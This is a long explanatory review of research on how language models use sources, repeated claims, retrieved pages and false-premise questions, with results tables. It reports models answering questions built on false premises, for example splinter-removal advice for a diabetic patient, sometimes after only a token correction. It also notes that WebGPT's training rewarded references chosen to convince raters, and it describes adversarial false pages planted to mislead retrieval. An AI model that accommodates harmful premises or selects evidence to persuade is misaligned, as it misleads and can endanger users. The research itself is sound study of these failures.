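In each trial, a model first answered a numerical question, such as one about trivia or a country's economy. The researchers then told it that a certain outlet had given some figure and asked, "What do you think now?" The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.

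Call the model's first answer P₁, its second answer P₂, the outlet's claim C and the truth T. The researchers calculated two quantities for each trial:

shift = |P₁ − P₂|

improvement = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

Improvement is positive when the claim is closer to the truth than the model's first answer. Suppose about 10% of body heat leaves through the head, but a model first answers 50%. A claim of 20% has an improvement of 40 − 10 = 30, while a claim of 80% has an improvement of 40 − 70 = −30. A good model would change its answer more in response to the 20% claim.

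Source discernment is the correlation between the shift and the outlet's reliability, and truth discernment is the correlation between the shift and the improvement. Both are Spearman correlations, which compare how the trials rank on two quantities. They range from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

The table shows results for five of the models. The last column shows how often each model kept a correct answer when an outlet contradicted it.

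| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92 |

No model had a source discernment above 0.06. Across all models, the shift correlated weakly with the outlet's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03). When a model was wrong and changed its answer, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than toward it.

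The correlations may hide a modest preference for reliable outlets because they pool questions whose answers differ greatly in size. A question about millions of people produces larger shifts than one about a percentage, whichever outlet makes the claim. The team's second measure avoids this by comparing only trials with the same question and the same claim. Models moved further for the more reliable outlet in 51% to 52% of these pairs, where chance is 50%. However, ties counted as half, which pulls the result toward 50%.

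A model that accepted every claim could easily have a negative truth discernment score, because it would move furthest for the wildest claims. This may explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of −0.25, since that model also gave up nearly half of its correct answers.

Newer and larger models were generally better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. Larger models had higher source discernment in two of four comparisons, but by less than 0.03. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge whether a figure is plausible, but judging an outlet takes specific knowledge about it.

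The models did have some of that knowledge. In one prompt, the researchers asked them to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to move their answers further for more reliable outlets. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores. With this prompt, source discernment rose to 0.089 using the published scores, or 0.46 using the models' own ratings. The models therefore misjudged some outlets and only partly acted on their own judgments.

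Another prompt asked models to combine their first answer with the new evidence by Bayesian updating, a formal method for revising beliefs. This made them better at judging sources, but they also abandoned more correct answers. Asking them to check first whether their original answer was right helped them keep correct answers. If that original answer repeats a popular myth, though, the same prompt might lead them to keep the wrong answer.

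Models also used claims best on the question sets where their own first answers were most accurate. This is a bad sign for misconceptions, where the model's first answer is wrong and outside information is most needed.

The experiment differed from real search because each model received one claim at a time and never had to choose between two pages. All the questions also had numerical answers. When the researchers presented the claim as a web search result to two smaller models, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, source discernment stayed close to zero. A newspaper's general reliability may be weak evidence about, say, Haiti's ratio of pupils to teachers in 1984, so a careful reader might not give it much weight either. Still, more than 90% of the American chatbot users surveyed agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more when the source is more reliable.

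### Does a model use what it knows about a source?

Some newer models do use a source's reliability when the prompt states it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources gave conflicting reports. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which report it supported. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed.

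| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Change in choice after the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |

All six models could almost always identify the better source. GPT-6 Sol chose that source's report every time, while Qwen3.8-27B ignored which source was better when choosing a report. The scenarios had no official right answer, since a source with a poor record can be right on a given occasion. But swapping the sources' records changed nothing else, so a change of zero in a model's choices means the records had no effect on them.

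Changing the prompt made a large difference for some models. For an older model, Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of the swap rose from 1 point to 26 when the researchers restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt. It reached 64 points when they organised those facts by source and added a rule for weighing the evidence. The same changes had almost no effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

These results are more encouraging than those of Ashkinaze and colleagues, but the task was easier. Web pages don't come with a count of how often their publisher has been right, so a model reading about body heat would have to estimate the reliability of Lake Jackson's website without one.

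### Many pages from one source

Ten pages that agree are strong evidence if ten people checked the claim independently, but they may all have copied it from one place. Suppose that a report is right 70% of the time and that, before reading anything, two answers are equally likely. One report makes the odds 7 to 3 in favour of its answer. Three independent reports that agree multiply those odds together:

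(7/3) × (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 12.7

Odds of 12.7 to 1 are a probability of about 93%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability stays at 70%.

Many cases fall in between, because writers who use the same source may each add mistakes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculates how much three agreeing reports from one source should count. When their errors are unrelated, they count as three independent reports. As the errors become more closely related, the number falls to 1.7, then 1.3, then 1.

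Popular myths spread by repetition. Many pages about heat loss through the head may derive from one army manual, and the 10% figure in the correction spread the same way. The number of pages on each side is therefore weak evidence about which side is right.

Copying is common in news too. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, analysed 200,000 English-language news articles and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article at another outlet. Most were news agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out the matching copies of many articles and the software used to detect copies can't recognise rewording. When language models rewrote 200 of the articles, the software matched none of the new versions to the originals.

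The team then tested whether models treat copies of a story as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, presented them as reports from invented outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. Some versions included a note that all the reports came from a single story. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report (%) | Three copies (%) | Three copies, with note (%) | Three wordings (%) | Three wordings, with note (%) |
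|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 | 57 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 | 36 |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, were far more likely to accept a claim after three identical copies than after one report, and the note made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all the copies when it had the note about their origin. Without a note, it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. Pages about a myth rarely match word for word, so the columns for different wordings are closer to what a search returns. Search results also don't come with a note about their common origin.

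Because the people were invented, the models had little to go on except the reports. Prior knowledge offered some protection. When a claim contradicted a well-known fact, phi4 and the two Gemini models accepted it 6% to 7% of the time with no report and 16% to 31% of the time with three copies of a report.

### Can repetition outweigh a better source?

Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could override models' preference for government sources, and that repeated text affected answers more than the number of sources did. When one government table contradicted one table from a social media account, the models generally favoured the government table. When two accounts supplied the same table, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, with an average change of 34 points. Printing one account's table twice produced a change of 30 points, but naming both accounts as sources for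 a single table produced a change of only 6 points.

The result for one account printed twice isn't fully consistent with Metales and colleagues' findings. Llama 3.2 3B was in both studies, and in Metales's it accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet. The tasks differed, though. Schuster's models had to choose between two conflicting answers, while Metales's had to judge a single claim.

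Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster's team had more success fine-tuning a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. With a prompt about credibility, the fine-tuning cut the effect of repetition by 79% in one test and kept 72.5% of the model's original preference for government sources.

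Newer models can take into account that sources share an origin when given that information. Zhang and colleagues described two speakers who relied on either the same original record or separate ones. Changing from a shared record to separate ones shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt an outside error more often when it matches one of their own candidate answers. A popular misconception is likely to be one of those candidates, which would give a repeated myth a further advantage.

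In one example, Liu and colleagues gave a model ten Google results and asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, where the law bans importing and selling gum but not chewing it. The model first answered correctly. When the researchers pointed out that the pages conflicted and asked it to answer again, it switched to the myth that chewing gum is illegal, on the grounds that "multiple authoritative documents" supported it, and listed four of them. The model's explanation didn't address whether the four pages had a common source.

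## When does retrieval turn a correct answer into a false one?

Retrieval does harm when a model already has the right answer and the pages it retrieves are wrong, and it helps in the reverse case. The net effect on accuracy depends on how often each case occurs and how readily the model changes its answer.

### Corrected and spoiled answers

Let p be the model's closed-book accuracy and q the chance that the retrieved pages support the right answer. Let u be the chance that a model with a wrong answer adopts a right one from the pages, and v the chance that a model with a right answer adopts a wrong one. The change in accuracy is:

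net change = (1 − p) × q × u − p × (1 − q) × v

Retrieval corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, so its net effect depends partly on how accurate the model is without it. Suppose the retrieved pages are right 60% of the time, and the model adopts their answer 70% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If the model's closed-book accuracy is 80%, retrieval corrects 8.4% of all answers and spoils 16%, so accuracy falls to 72.4%. If its closed-book accuracy is 50%, retrieval corrects 21% and spoils 10%, so accuracy rises to 61%.

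Both models read the same pages in the same way, but the stronger one has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. With these numbers, retrieval helps any model whose closed-book accuracy is below about 68% and harms any model above that. Retrieval would neither help nor harm the 80% model if the pages were right 74% of the time. Pages slightly less accurate than the model can still help it if it adopts right answers more readily than wrong ones.

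So far, we have assumed that the pages are equally likely to be right whether the model is right or wrong. With popular misconceptions, the model and the web tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the pages are right only 30% of the time when the 50% model is wrong, but 90% of the time when it is right. The pages are still right 60% of the time overall, but accuracy now rises only to 58%. The table also shows the 80% model with related errors, where the pages are right 30% of the time when the model is wrong and 67.5% of the time when it is right.

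| Closed-book accuracy (%) | Errors of model and pages | Corrected (%) | Spoiled (%) | Accuracy with retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Unrelated | 21.0 | 10.0 | 61.0 |
| 50 | Related | 10.5 | 2.5 | 58.0 |
| 80 | Unrelated | 8.4 | 16.0 | 72.4 |
| 80 | Related | 4.2 | 13.0 | 71.2 |

When the model and the web pages make related errors, retrieval corrects fewer false answers and spoils fewer correct ones, because the pages more often agree with the model. Overall accuracy changes by only a few points, but retrieval corrects half as many false answers as before. Most of the remaining false answers also appear on the web, so a small change in overall accuracy can hide a large failure on misconceptions.

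### Ordinary facts

When no myth is involved, search usually corrects far more answers than it spoils. Kale tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 681 questions about dated facts where the model chose to search. Search corrected 295 of its 438 wrong answers (67%) and spoiled 33 of its 243 right ones (14%). At those rates, search would help any model with a closed-book accuracy below about 83%, though a stronger model would probably have different rates. When a myth is popular, search should spoil more answers and correct fewer.

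Search also made the models overconfident. Kale asked each model to state its confidence and compared this with how often it was right. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the average gap grew from 0.14 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 with search available, even though its accuracy rose. Users may therefore get little warning from a model's stated confidence when search has turned a correct answer into a false one.

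### Search results on health questions

On the 150 health questions that Fernández-Pichel and colleagues used, the models answered about 80% correctly, while only 50–70% of search results gave the right answer. But among the results that gave a clear answer, 80–90% were right, so the questions don't match the illustration's unfavourable case. If pages are right 85% of the time and u and v are the same as before, the formula predicts that a model with 80% accuracy would improve to about 86%.

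The team then gave five models one passage at a time from Google's top five results. On the 50 questions about COVID-19, four of the five models got worse. Most models had answered these questions best without help, so they had the least room to improve on them. On the other 100 questions, the models generally improved, but few of the differences were statistically significant. Text-davinci-002, an older version of GPT-3, improved the most. With one prompt, its score rose from 36% to more than 70% on one set of 50 questions.

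When the researchers supplied three passages together, accuracy depended on how many were correct. The models rarely failed when all three were correct, but accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong, especially on the first two sets of questions.

There is some evidence that models and search engines fail on the same questions. Each set had a few questions that no model answered correctly. The table shows how often the engines' top ten results gave the right answer to these questions and to the whole set.

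| Question set | All questions (%) | Questions every model failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (COVID-19) | 53 | 6 |
| 2021 | 50 | 23 |
| 2022 | 60 | 4 |

These gaps are large, but they come from very few questions, and results with no clear answer count as failures. Some of the models' failures are debatable. When asked whether bleach can prevent COVID-19, the models warned against drinking it, but the official answer was "yes" because bleach disinfects surfaces. A better example of a shared misconception is that evening primrose oil helps eczema. GPT-4 answered that some research suggests it may help, which contradicts the medical evidence.

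Wrong pages also seem to cluster on particular questions. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues simulated one user who accepts the first clear answer in the results and another who takes a majority vote of three answers. If each answer were independently right 85% of the time, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But the user who checked three answers made no fewer wrong decisions than the other. Reading more results may not help a model either if the results share a mistake.

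### When researchers choose the pages

Search results vary, so some researchers have chosen the pages themselves to measure how much a wrong one matters. In *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear*, Zuccon and Koopman (2023) first asked ChatGPT 100 health questions from the same competition, such as whether apple cider vinegar works for ear infections. It answered 80% correctly. For 35 of these questions, they then added a web page that supported or opposed the treatment, and told the model to consider its own knowledge as well. With the added pages, it answered 63% correctly.

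When ChatGPT was given a page, about half of its errors were on questions it had answered correctly without one. The pages corrected few of its wrong answers. The two accuracy figures come from different numbers of questions, but the breakdown of errors suggests that ChatGPT would have scored about 80% on the smaller set too.

The 17-point drop doesn't show how a real search would affect accuracy. The researchers used up to three pages for and three against each treatment, so on many questions about half of the pages were wrong. At that proportion, the formula with the earlier values of u and v predicts a fall from 80% to 67%, not far from the actual result. A search engine that returned mostly correct pages could have improved the same model's accuracy.

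Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. They used questions for which the competition's assessors had found at least one helpful page and one harmful page. Helpful pages agreed with medical consensus, and harmful pages contradicted it. Each model answered with no page and then with one page at a time. The table shows accuracy on 27 questions about general health. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of pages that would have to be helpful for retrieval to leave accuracy unchanged.

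| Model | No page (%) | Helpful page (%) | Harmful page (%) | Break-even share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 85 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 56 |
| Phi-4 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 34.8 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.0 | 92.6 | 33.7 | 50 |

When given a harmful page, all six models scored between 34% and 43%, whatever their closed-book accuracy. GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly than Phi-4 without retrieval but scored only three points higher with a harmful page, so its accuracy fell further.

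These results also give rough values for the formula. Assuming that helpful pages never make a right answer wrong and harmful pages never correct a wrong one, GPT-5 adopted right answers about 93% of the time and wrong ones about 47%. If 85% of the pages that answer a health question are right, as the search engine results suggest, GPT-5 would gain about nine points from retrieval and GPT-4.1 almost nothing. These estimates are approximate because the calculation combines two experiments and 27 questions is a small sample.

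Harmful pages did less damage on 22 questions about COVID-19 than on the general questions. They lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86.3% to 80.2% and GPT-4.1's from 86.3% to 70.3%. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest this is because developers put more effort into training models to resist COVID-19 misinformation. The general questions included folk remedies such as duct tape for warts and toothpaste for pimples, which get less public attention. If this explanation is right, models are best protected against well-known false beliefs, for which a search is also most likely to find a correction.

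The harmful pages in the table were ordinary ones written by people. The researchers also tested pages that a language model had written from scratch to support the wrong answer. When given one of these, GPT-5 scored 2.6% on the general questions and 31.1% on the COVID-19 questions. Fluent false pages are evidently more persuasive than typical human-written ones, and they are cheap to produce.

Adding one helpful page restored some of the lost accuracy. With only a model-written false page, GPT-4.1 scored 1.7% on general questions worded to favour the right answer. Adding a helpful page raised its score to 39% when that page came first and 45% when it came second. When eight of ten passages were helpful, its accuracy was close to 100%.

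### Political claims and Reddit posts

In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that retrieval lowered accuracy in every system they tested on political claims. Their benchmark, RAGuard, contains 2,648 statements by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. About half are true. The team left out claims rated "half true", so a model could answer only true or false, and guessing would score about 50%.

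The documents were 16,331 Reddit posts that the researchers found by searching for keywords from the claims. Each model judged every claim without any posts, then with the post most similar to the claim, then with the five most similar. The prompt included a warning that the context might be irrelevant or wrong.

| Model | No posts (%) | One post (%) | Five posts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 |
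| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |
| OLMo 1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 |

The losses with one post were modest, and o4-mini's drop of less than a point could be chance. But all eight models scored lower, including weak ones with many errors to correct, whereas in the earlier illustration a model with 60% accuracy would have gained from retrieval.

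Unrelated posts may explain the difference. The formula assumes that pages support either the right answer or a wrong one, but 72.5% of the posts did neither. Unrelated posts can still distract a model, and they lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 61.1% to 50.2%. Models also misread relevant posts. One model treated a user's question about whether it was normal to pay so much tax as evidence of a tax increase, and an accurate post about job growth in 2024 led models to reject a claim about the 2000s.

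Zeng and colleagues also labelled posts as supporting or misleading, based on their effect on a model rather than their truth. They had GPT-4 judge each claim using only the post, and labelled the post misleading if GPT-4 got the claim wrong. All eight models scored below 50% when given only misleading posts. This is partly because the posts were selected for having misled GPT-4, so the result can't show how often Reddit misleads models. The results in the table don't have this problem, because the ordinary searches ignored the labels.

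The labels seem to capture more than GPT-4's quirks, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels for a sample of the posts largely matched them. GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, was the most accurate of the eight models on the misleading posts, at 46%.

People may handle such posts better. Four people judged 64 of the claims before and after reading a post. The two who knew little about politics improved, while the two experts did about equally well both times. Four people are too few to generalize from, but the posts did contain some useful information.

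### The same kind of claim with the web available

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* that searching the open web greatly helped some models on PolitiFact claims. They tested 15 models, using about 6,100 claims for those with search. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or reply that it lacked information. The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1, giving each rating equal weight.

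Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. Gemini models did worse with search than without it, but they almost never cited a web page, so they may have barely used the results.

GPT-4o cited the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers with search, so it was often looking up the official verdict. This is easier than judging a new claim, but it is a fair test of whether a system can find an existing correction. When DeVerna and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o summaries of PolitiFact's articles that included the verdicts, its score reached 0.90.

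GPT-4o lost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy when given a Reddit post, but improved greatly with open web search on similar claims. The two tests used different scores and different versions of the task, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable. The effects most likely went in opposite directions because the open web included PolitiFact's articles, while the other collection contained only Reddit posts. A famous myth with many debunking pages is closer to the web search test, while a belief that people discuss but nobody has checked is closer to the Reddit test.

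### One false page at the top of the results

A single false page can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, even when accurate pages are plentiful. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Models could search these articles and open as many as they wanted within 100 rounds. In half of the tests, the researchers placed one plausible false article at the top of the first search results and left all the true articles available.

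| Model | Without the false article (%) | With the false article (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost no questions correctly with or without the false article. The questions were answerable, since people using the same search tool on 50 of them scored 98% without the article and 93% with it.

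The models barely searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page visits per question with the article and 6.5 without it. One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million, while the false article gave $8.7 million and cited an invented study. GPT-4o opened only the false article and gave the wrong figure with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

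The false article in this example was written like a debunking page. It called the correct figure widely misreported and claimed that, "contrary to popular belief", this figure had applied only to an earlier draft of the law. A model that has learned to rely on pages that correct misconceptions could be misled by a false page in the same style.

The experiment deliberately removes the model's prior knowledge. The people, laws and organisations don't exist outside the invented worlds, and Shah and Ozgur dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly from memory in at least two of four attempts. The formula's p is therefore close to zero, and retrieval has almost no correct closed-book answers to turn false. Even with the false article, GPT-5 probably did better than it would have without search. The article led it to give false answers where it would otherwise have found the correct ones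 by searching.

This is good evidence about facts that a model has never encountered, such as details of a breaking news story. It is weaker evidence about popular myths, because what the model learned in training also matters. A model that has learned the truth about body heat might reject a false page, as models did more often on the COVID-19 questions. If it has learned the myth instead, it might be even less likely to look beyond a first result that agrees with it.

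Another difference is that many web pages repeat a popular myth, whereas the invented worlds had a single false article contradicted by several independent ones. A reader could identify that article by comparing it with the others, but the same comparison on the web could favour the false answer.

The experiment also doesn't show that the top position caused the damage, because the researchers didn't try placing the article lower. In the health tests, the order of two pages made little difference to GPT-4.1, but it received both pages in its prompt. The models in the invented worlds chose which articles to open, and they might not have opened one further down the list.

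### Bad pages or bad reading?

Researchers disagree about whether search or reading causes more of the failures. Kale had two people examine a sample of Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong answers to the questions about dated facts. They attributed 58% to poor search queries, 28% to poor sources and 15% to misuse of good evidence. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), by contrast, reports that two models tested on fast-changing facts failed more often after retrieval than before or during it. Both kinds of failure occurred in the invented worlds, where some models never opened a true article and others read several but still gave the false answer. None of these tests used popular myths.

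The formula can roughly estimate how much each improvement would help. In the first illustration, retrieval lowered the model's accuracy from 80% to 72.4%. If the pages were right 70% of the time instead of 60%, its accuracy with retrieval would be 77.8%. If the model adopted wrong answers 40% of the time instead of 50%, its accuracy would be 75.6%. Both improvements together would bring it to 80.2%, barely above the 80% it achieves without retrieval.

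## What happens when the question itself assumes the myth?

A false-premise question, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", assumes something false. People who believe a myth have little reason to ask whether it is true, so they may ask about its causes or what to do about it. When a system with search gets such a question, the assumption can pass into the search query, which then matches pages that share it. The model can also answer the question without pointing out that the premise is false.

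### One myth, two questions

Suppose one user asks whether we lose most of our heat through the head, and another asks why we do. The table shows queries a model might write for each.

| Question | Plausible queries | Pages that match well |
|---|---|---|
| Do we lose most of our heat through the head? | "body heat loss through head percentage", "body heat head myth or fact" | Pages that measure the head's share or discuss the claim, like the Cleveland Clinic's |
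| Why do we lose most of our heat through the head? | "why most body heat lost through head", "head heat loss causes blood vessels scalp" | Pages that explain the supposed effect or give advice based on it, like Lake Jackson's |

The first two queries leave the answer open. The other two are about what causes the effect, and a page that denies the effect has no causes to list. Because this myth is famous, the second user's search would probably still find some corrections.

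Even an accurate page can be used to support the myth. A model searching for reasons could report the 42% faster cooling from the cold-water experiment described earlier, leave out how little the head added to heat loss, and strengthen the user's belief in the myth.

A model that has learned the correct fact may recognise the myth and search for a correction, however the user words the question. A question that assumes the myth should therefore do the most harm when the model has learned the myth too.

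### How an assumption selects its sources

People who believe raw milk is good for them will search in words that reflect that belief, as a researcher points out in HT World. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured how much such wording matters by sending 178 health queries to Google's AI summaries and to Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers with citations.

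Some queries were about 13 diagnoses that doctors dispute. When the query was just the condition's name, every answer mentioned the dispute. When the query asked for the condition's symptoms, which implies that the condition exists, only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did. The answers could leave out the dispute even when the pages they cited discussed it.

The researchers also asked why each of 28 medical procedures is safe and why it is dangerous, then compared the pages that the two answers cited:

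similarity = pages cited in both answers / pages cited in either answer

The average overlap in cited pages was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If every answer cited ten pages, the two answers would share about three pages on Google and five on Perplexity. When both answers cited the same page, they used different parts of it. A balanced page about double mastectomy could supply one user with only the risks and another with only the benefits.

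Wong and colleagues argue that a system can therefore reinforce a patient's misconception even when every sentence in its answer is true and sourced. The figures for disputed diagnoses are good evidence for this, although they cover only 13 conditions. The comparison of sources is weaker, because questions about safety and danger should bring back somewhat different pages, and the researchers didn't measure how much the sources change between two neutral wordings.

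Other evidence on wording is mixed. In their audit of pregnancy and baby care queries, described earlier, Hu and colleagues found no sign that Google's AI summaries echoed a query's slant. The two results may be compatible, because a summary could keep a neutral tone and still omit that a diagnosis is disputed. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chatbot that accepts a false premise may favour unreliable sources that support it. However, most of the chatbots tested cited only slightly more such sources for believers than for fact-checkers.

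In 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI reported that WebGPT usually accepted a question's implicit assumptions, but their small experiment only partly supports this. They chose well-known conspiracy theories and misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each, 60 questions in all. For the myth about carrots and night vision, the affirming version was "How many carrots should a person eat to see in the dark?"

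Questions that affirmed a myth seemed to get inaccurate answers more often, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. However, the models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the question's stance had no clear effect on this. Both results can be true because the researchers could count an answer as inaccurate even if it rejected the myth. They did so whenever they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims.

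Nakano and colleagues also warn that their training method rewards a model for choosing references that human raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. A loaded question makes this easier, because the model can infer from the wording which side to support.

### False premises in real questions

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found false premises in about a quarter of roughly 8,400 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", the forum that supplied most of WebGPT's training questions. One person asked how power plants store current, which they don't do. Other false premises were less explicit. Someone who asked how martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking their hands wrongly assumed that the blocks are strong.

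CREPE requires a system to detect whether a question has a false premise and, if so, write out the premise and a correction. Models from 2022 were moderately good at identifying what a question assumed but had difficulty determining whether it was true. Yu and colleagues attribute much of this difficulty to retrieval, because a passage on the question's topic may not address its premise. For example, a passage about power plants may not mention that they don't store current.

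The benchmark's labels come from the most upvoted reply to each question. If that reply corrected a premise, annotators marked the premise as false. This saved them from researching every question, but it is risky for popular misconceptions because the people voting may believe the myth too.

A model's confidence barely predicts whether a question has a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 500 CREPE questions with false premises and 500 without. If you picked one question from each group and guessed that the model was less confident about the one with the false premise, you would be right 49% to 58% of the time, while chance would give 50%. This is expected for popular myths, because a model that has learned a myth as fact should be no less confident about a question that assumes it.

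Later benchmarks include (QA)², which uses common search engine queries, and FreshQA, whose false-premise questions require an explicit rebuttal. In 2024, Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi studied health questions with built-in assumptions. Vykopal and colleagues cite their paper among the evidence that models often endorse such assumptions. More recent tests use longer questions that place the false premise within a patient's story.

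### Correcting the premise and answering anyway

In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 994 myths about cancer and had language models write patients' questions that assume them. One question is about how an uncle with colorectal cancer can manage social situations with a permanent colostomy bag. It assumes that he will always need the bag, though surgeons can often reconnect the bowel. The team kept questions whose false assumptions a model had failed to correct, and 585 remained after cancer doctors checked them.

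An answer passed only if it fully corrected the question's false premise. GPT-5 passed most often, at 42.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 41.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet at 40.0%. GPT-4o passed 5.8% of the time. The models apparently answered without web search.

The scores don't measure how often models miss false premises in ordinary use, because every question had already fooled GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About half of the candidate questions came from the run that targeted GPT-4o, which helps explain that model's very low score.

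For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 real questions from a medical forum on Reddit where a clinician had corrected the patient's assumption instead of simply answering. In an example based on these, a woman with diabetes asks how to remove a splinter from her red, injured toe. She needs urgent medical care, so instructions for removing it could do harm.

The researchers tested five models on 100 of the questions. An answer "addressed" the problem if it corrected at least one false assumption, and "accommodated" it if it still provided what the patient had asked for. The table also shows results when the models received five retrieved passages, and when the prompt listed the false assumptions.

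| Model | Addressed (%) | Addressed, with passages (%) | Accommodated (%) | Accommodated, with passages (%) | Accommodated, assumptions listed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 75 | 73 | 67 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 69 | 60 | 49 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 43 | 74 | 52 | 39 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71 | 36 | 74 | 43 | 40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72 | 67 | 80 | 63 | 49 |

GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of its answers and accommodated one in 73%, so at least 61% of its answers did both. For the body heat question, such an answer might explain that the head loses only about 10% of our heat and then list reasons why the head loses so much. HT World describes similar behaviour in chatbots asked for alternative therapies that work better than chemotherapy. The chatbots usually warned that such therapies can be harmful, then listed some anyway.

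The measure of accommodation is strict because it counts any answer that explains how to remove the splinter, even one that first tells the patient to see a doctor. But doctors who read ten GPT-5 answers that had addressed an assumption found that in three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, so a worried patient could easily miss it.

Listing the false assumptions in the prompt made nearly every model's answers address them, but GPT-5 still answered 60% of the questions as asked. Even perfect retrieval can only show the model that a premise is false, and the model must still decide not to answer the question as asked. Sambara and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to equate being helpful with answering the user's question.

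### With and without search

In that experiment, adding retrieved passages made every model less likely to give patients what they had asked for and less likely to correct the assumption. One possible reason is that the passages drew the models toward general medical information and away from the details of the patient's question.

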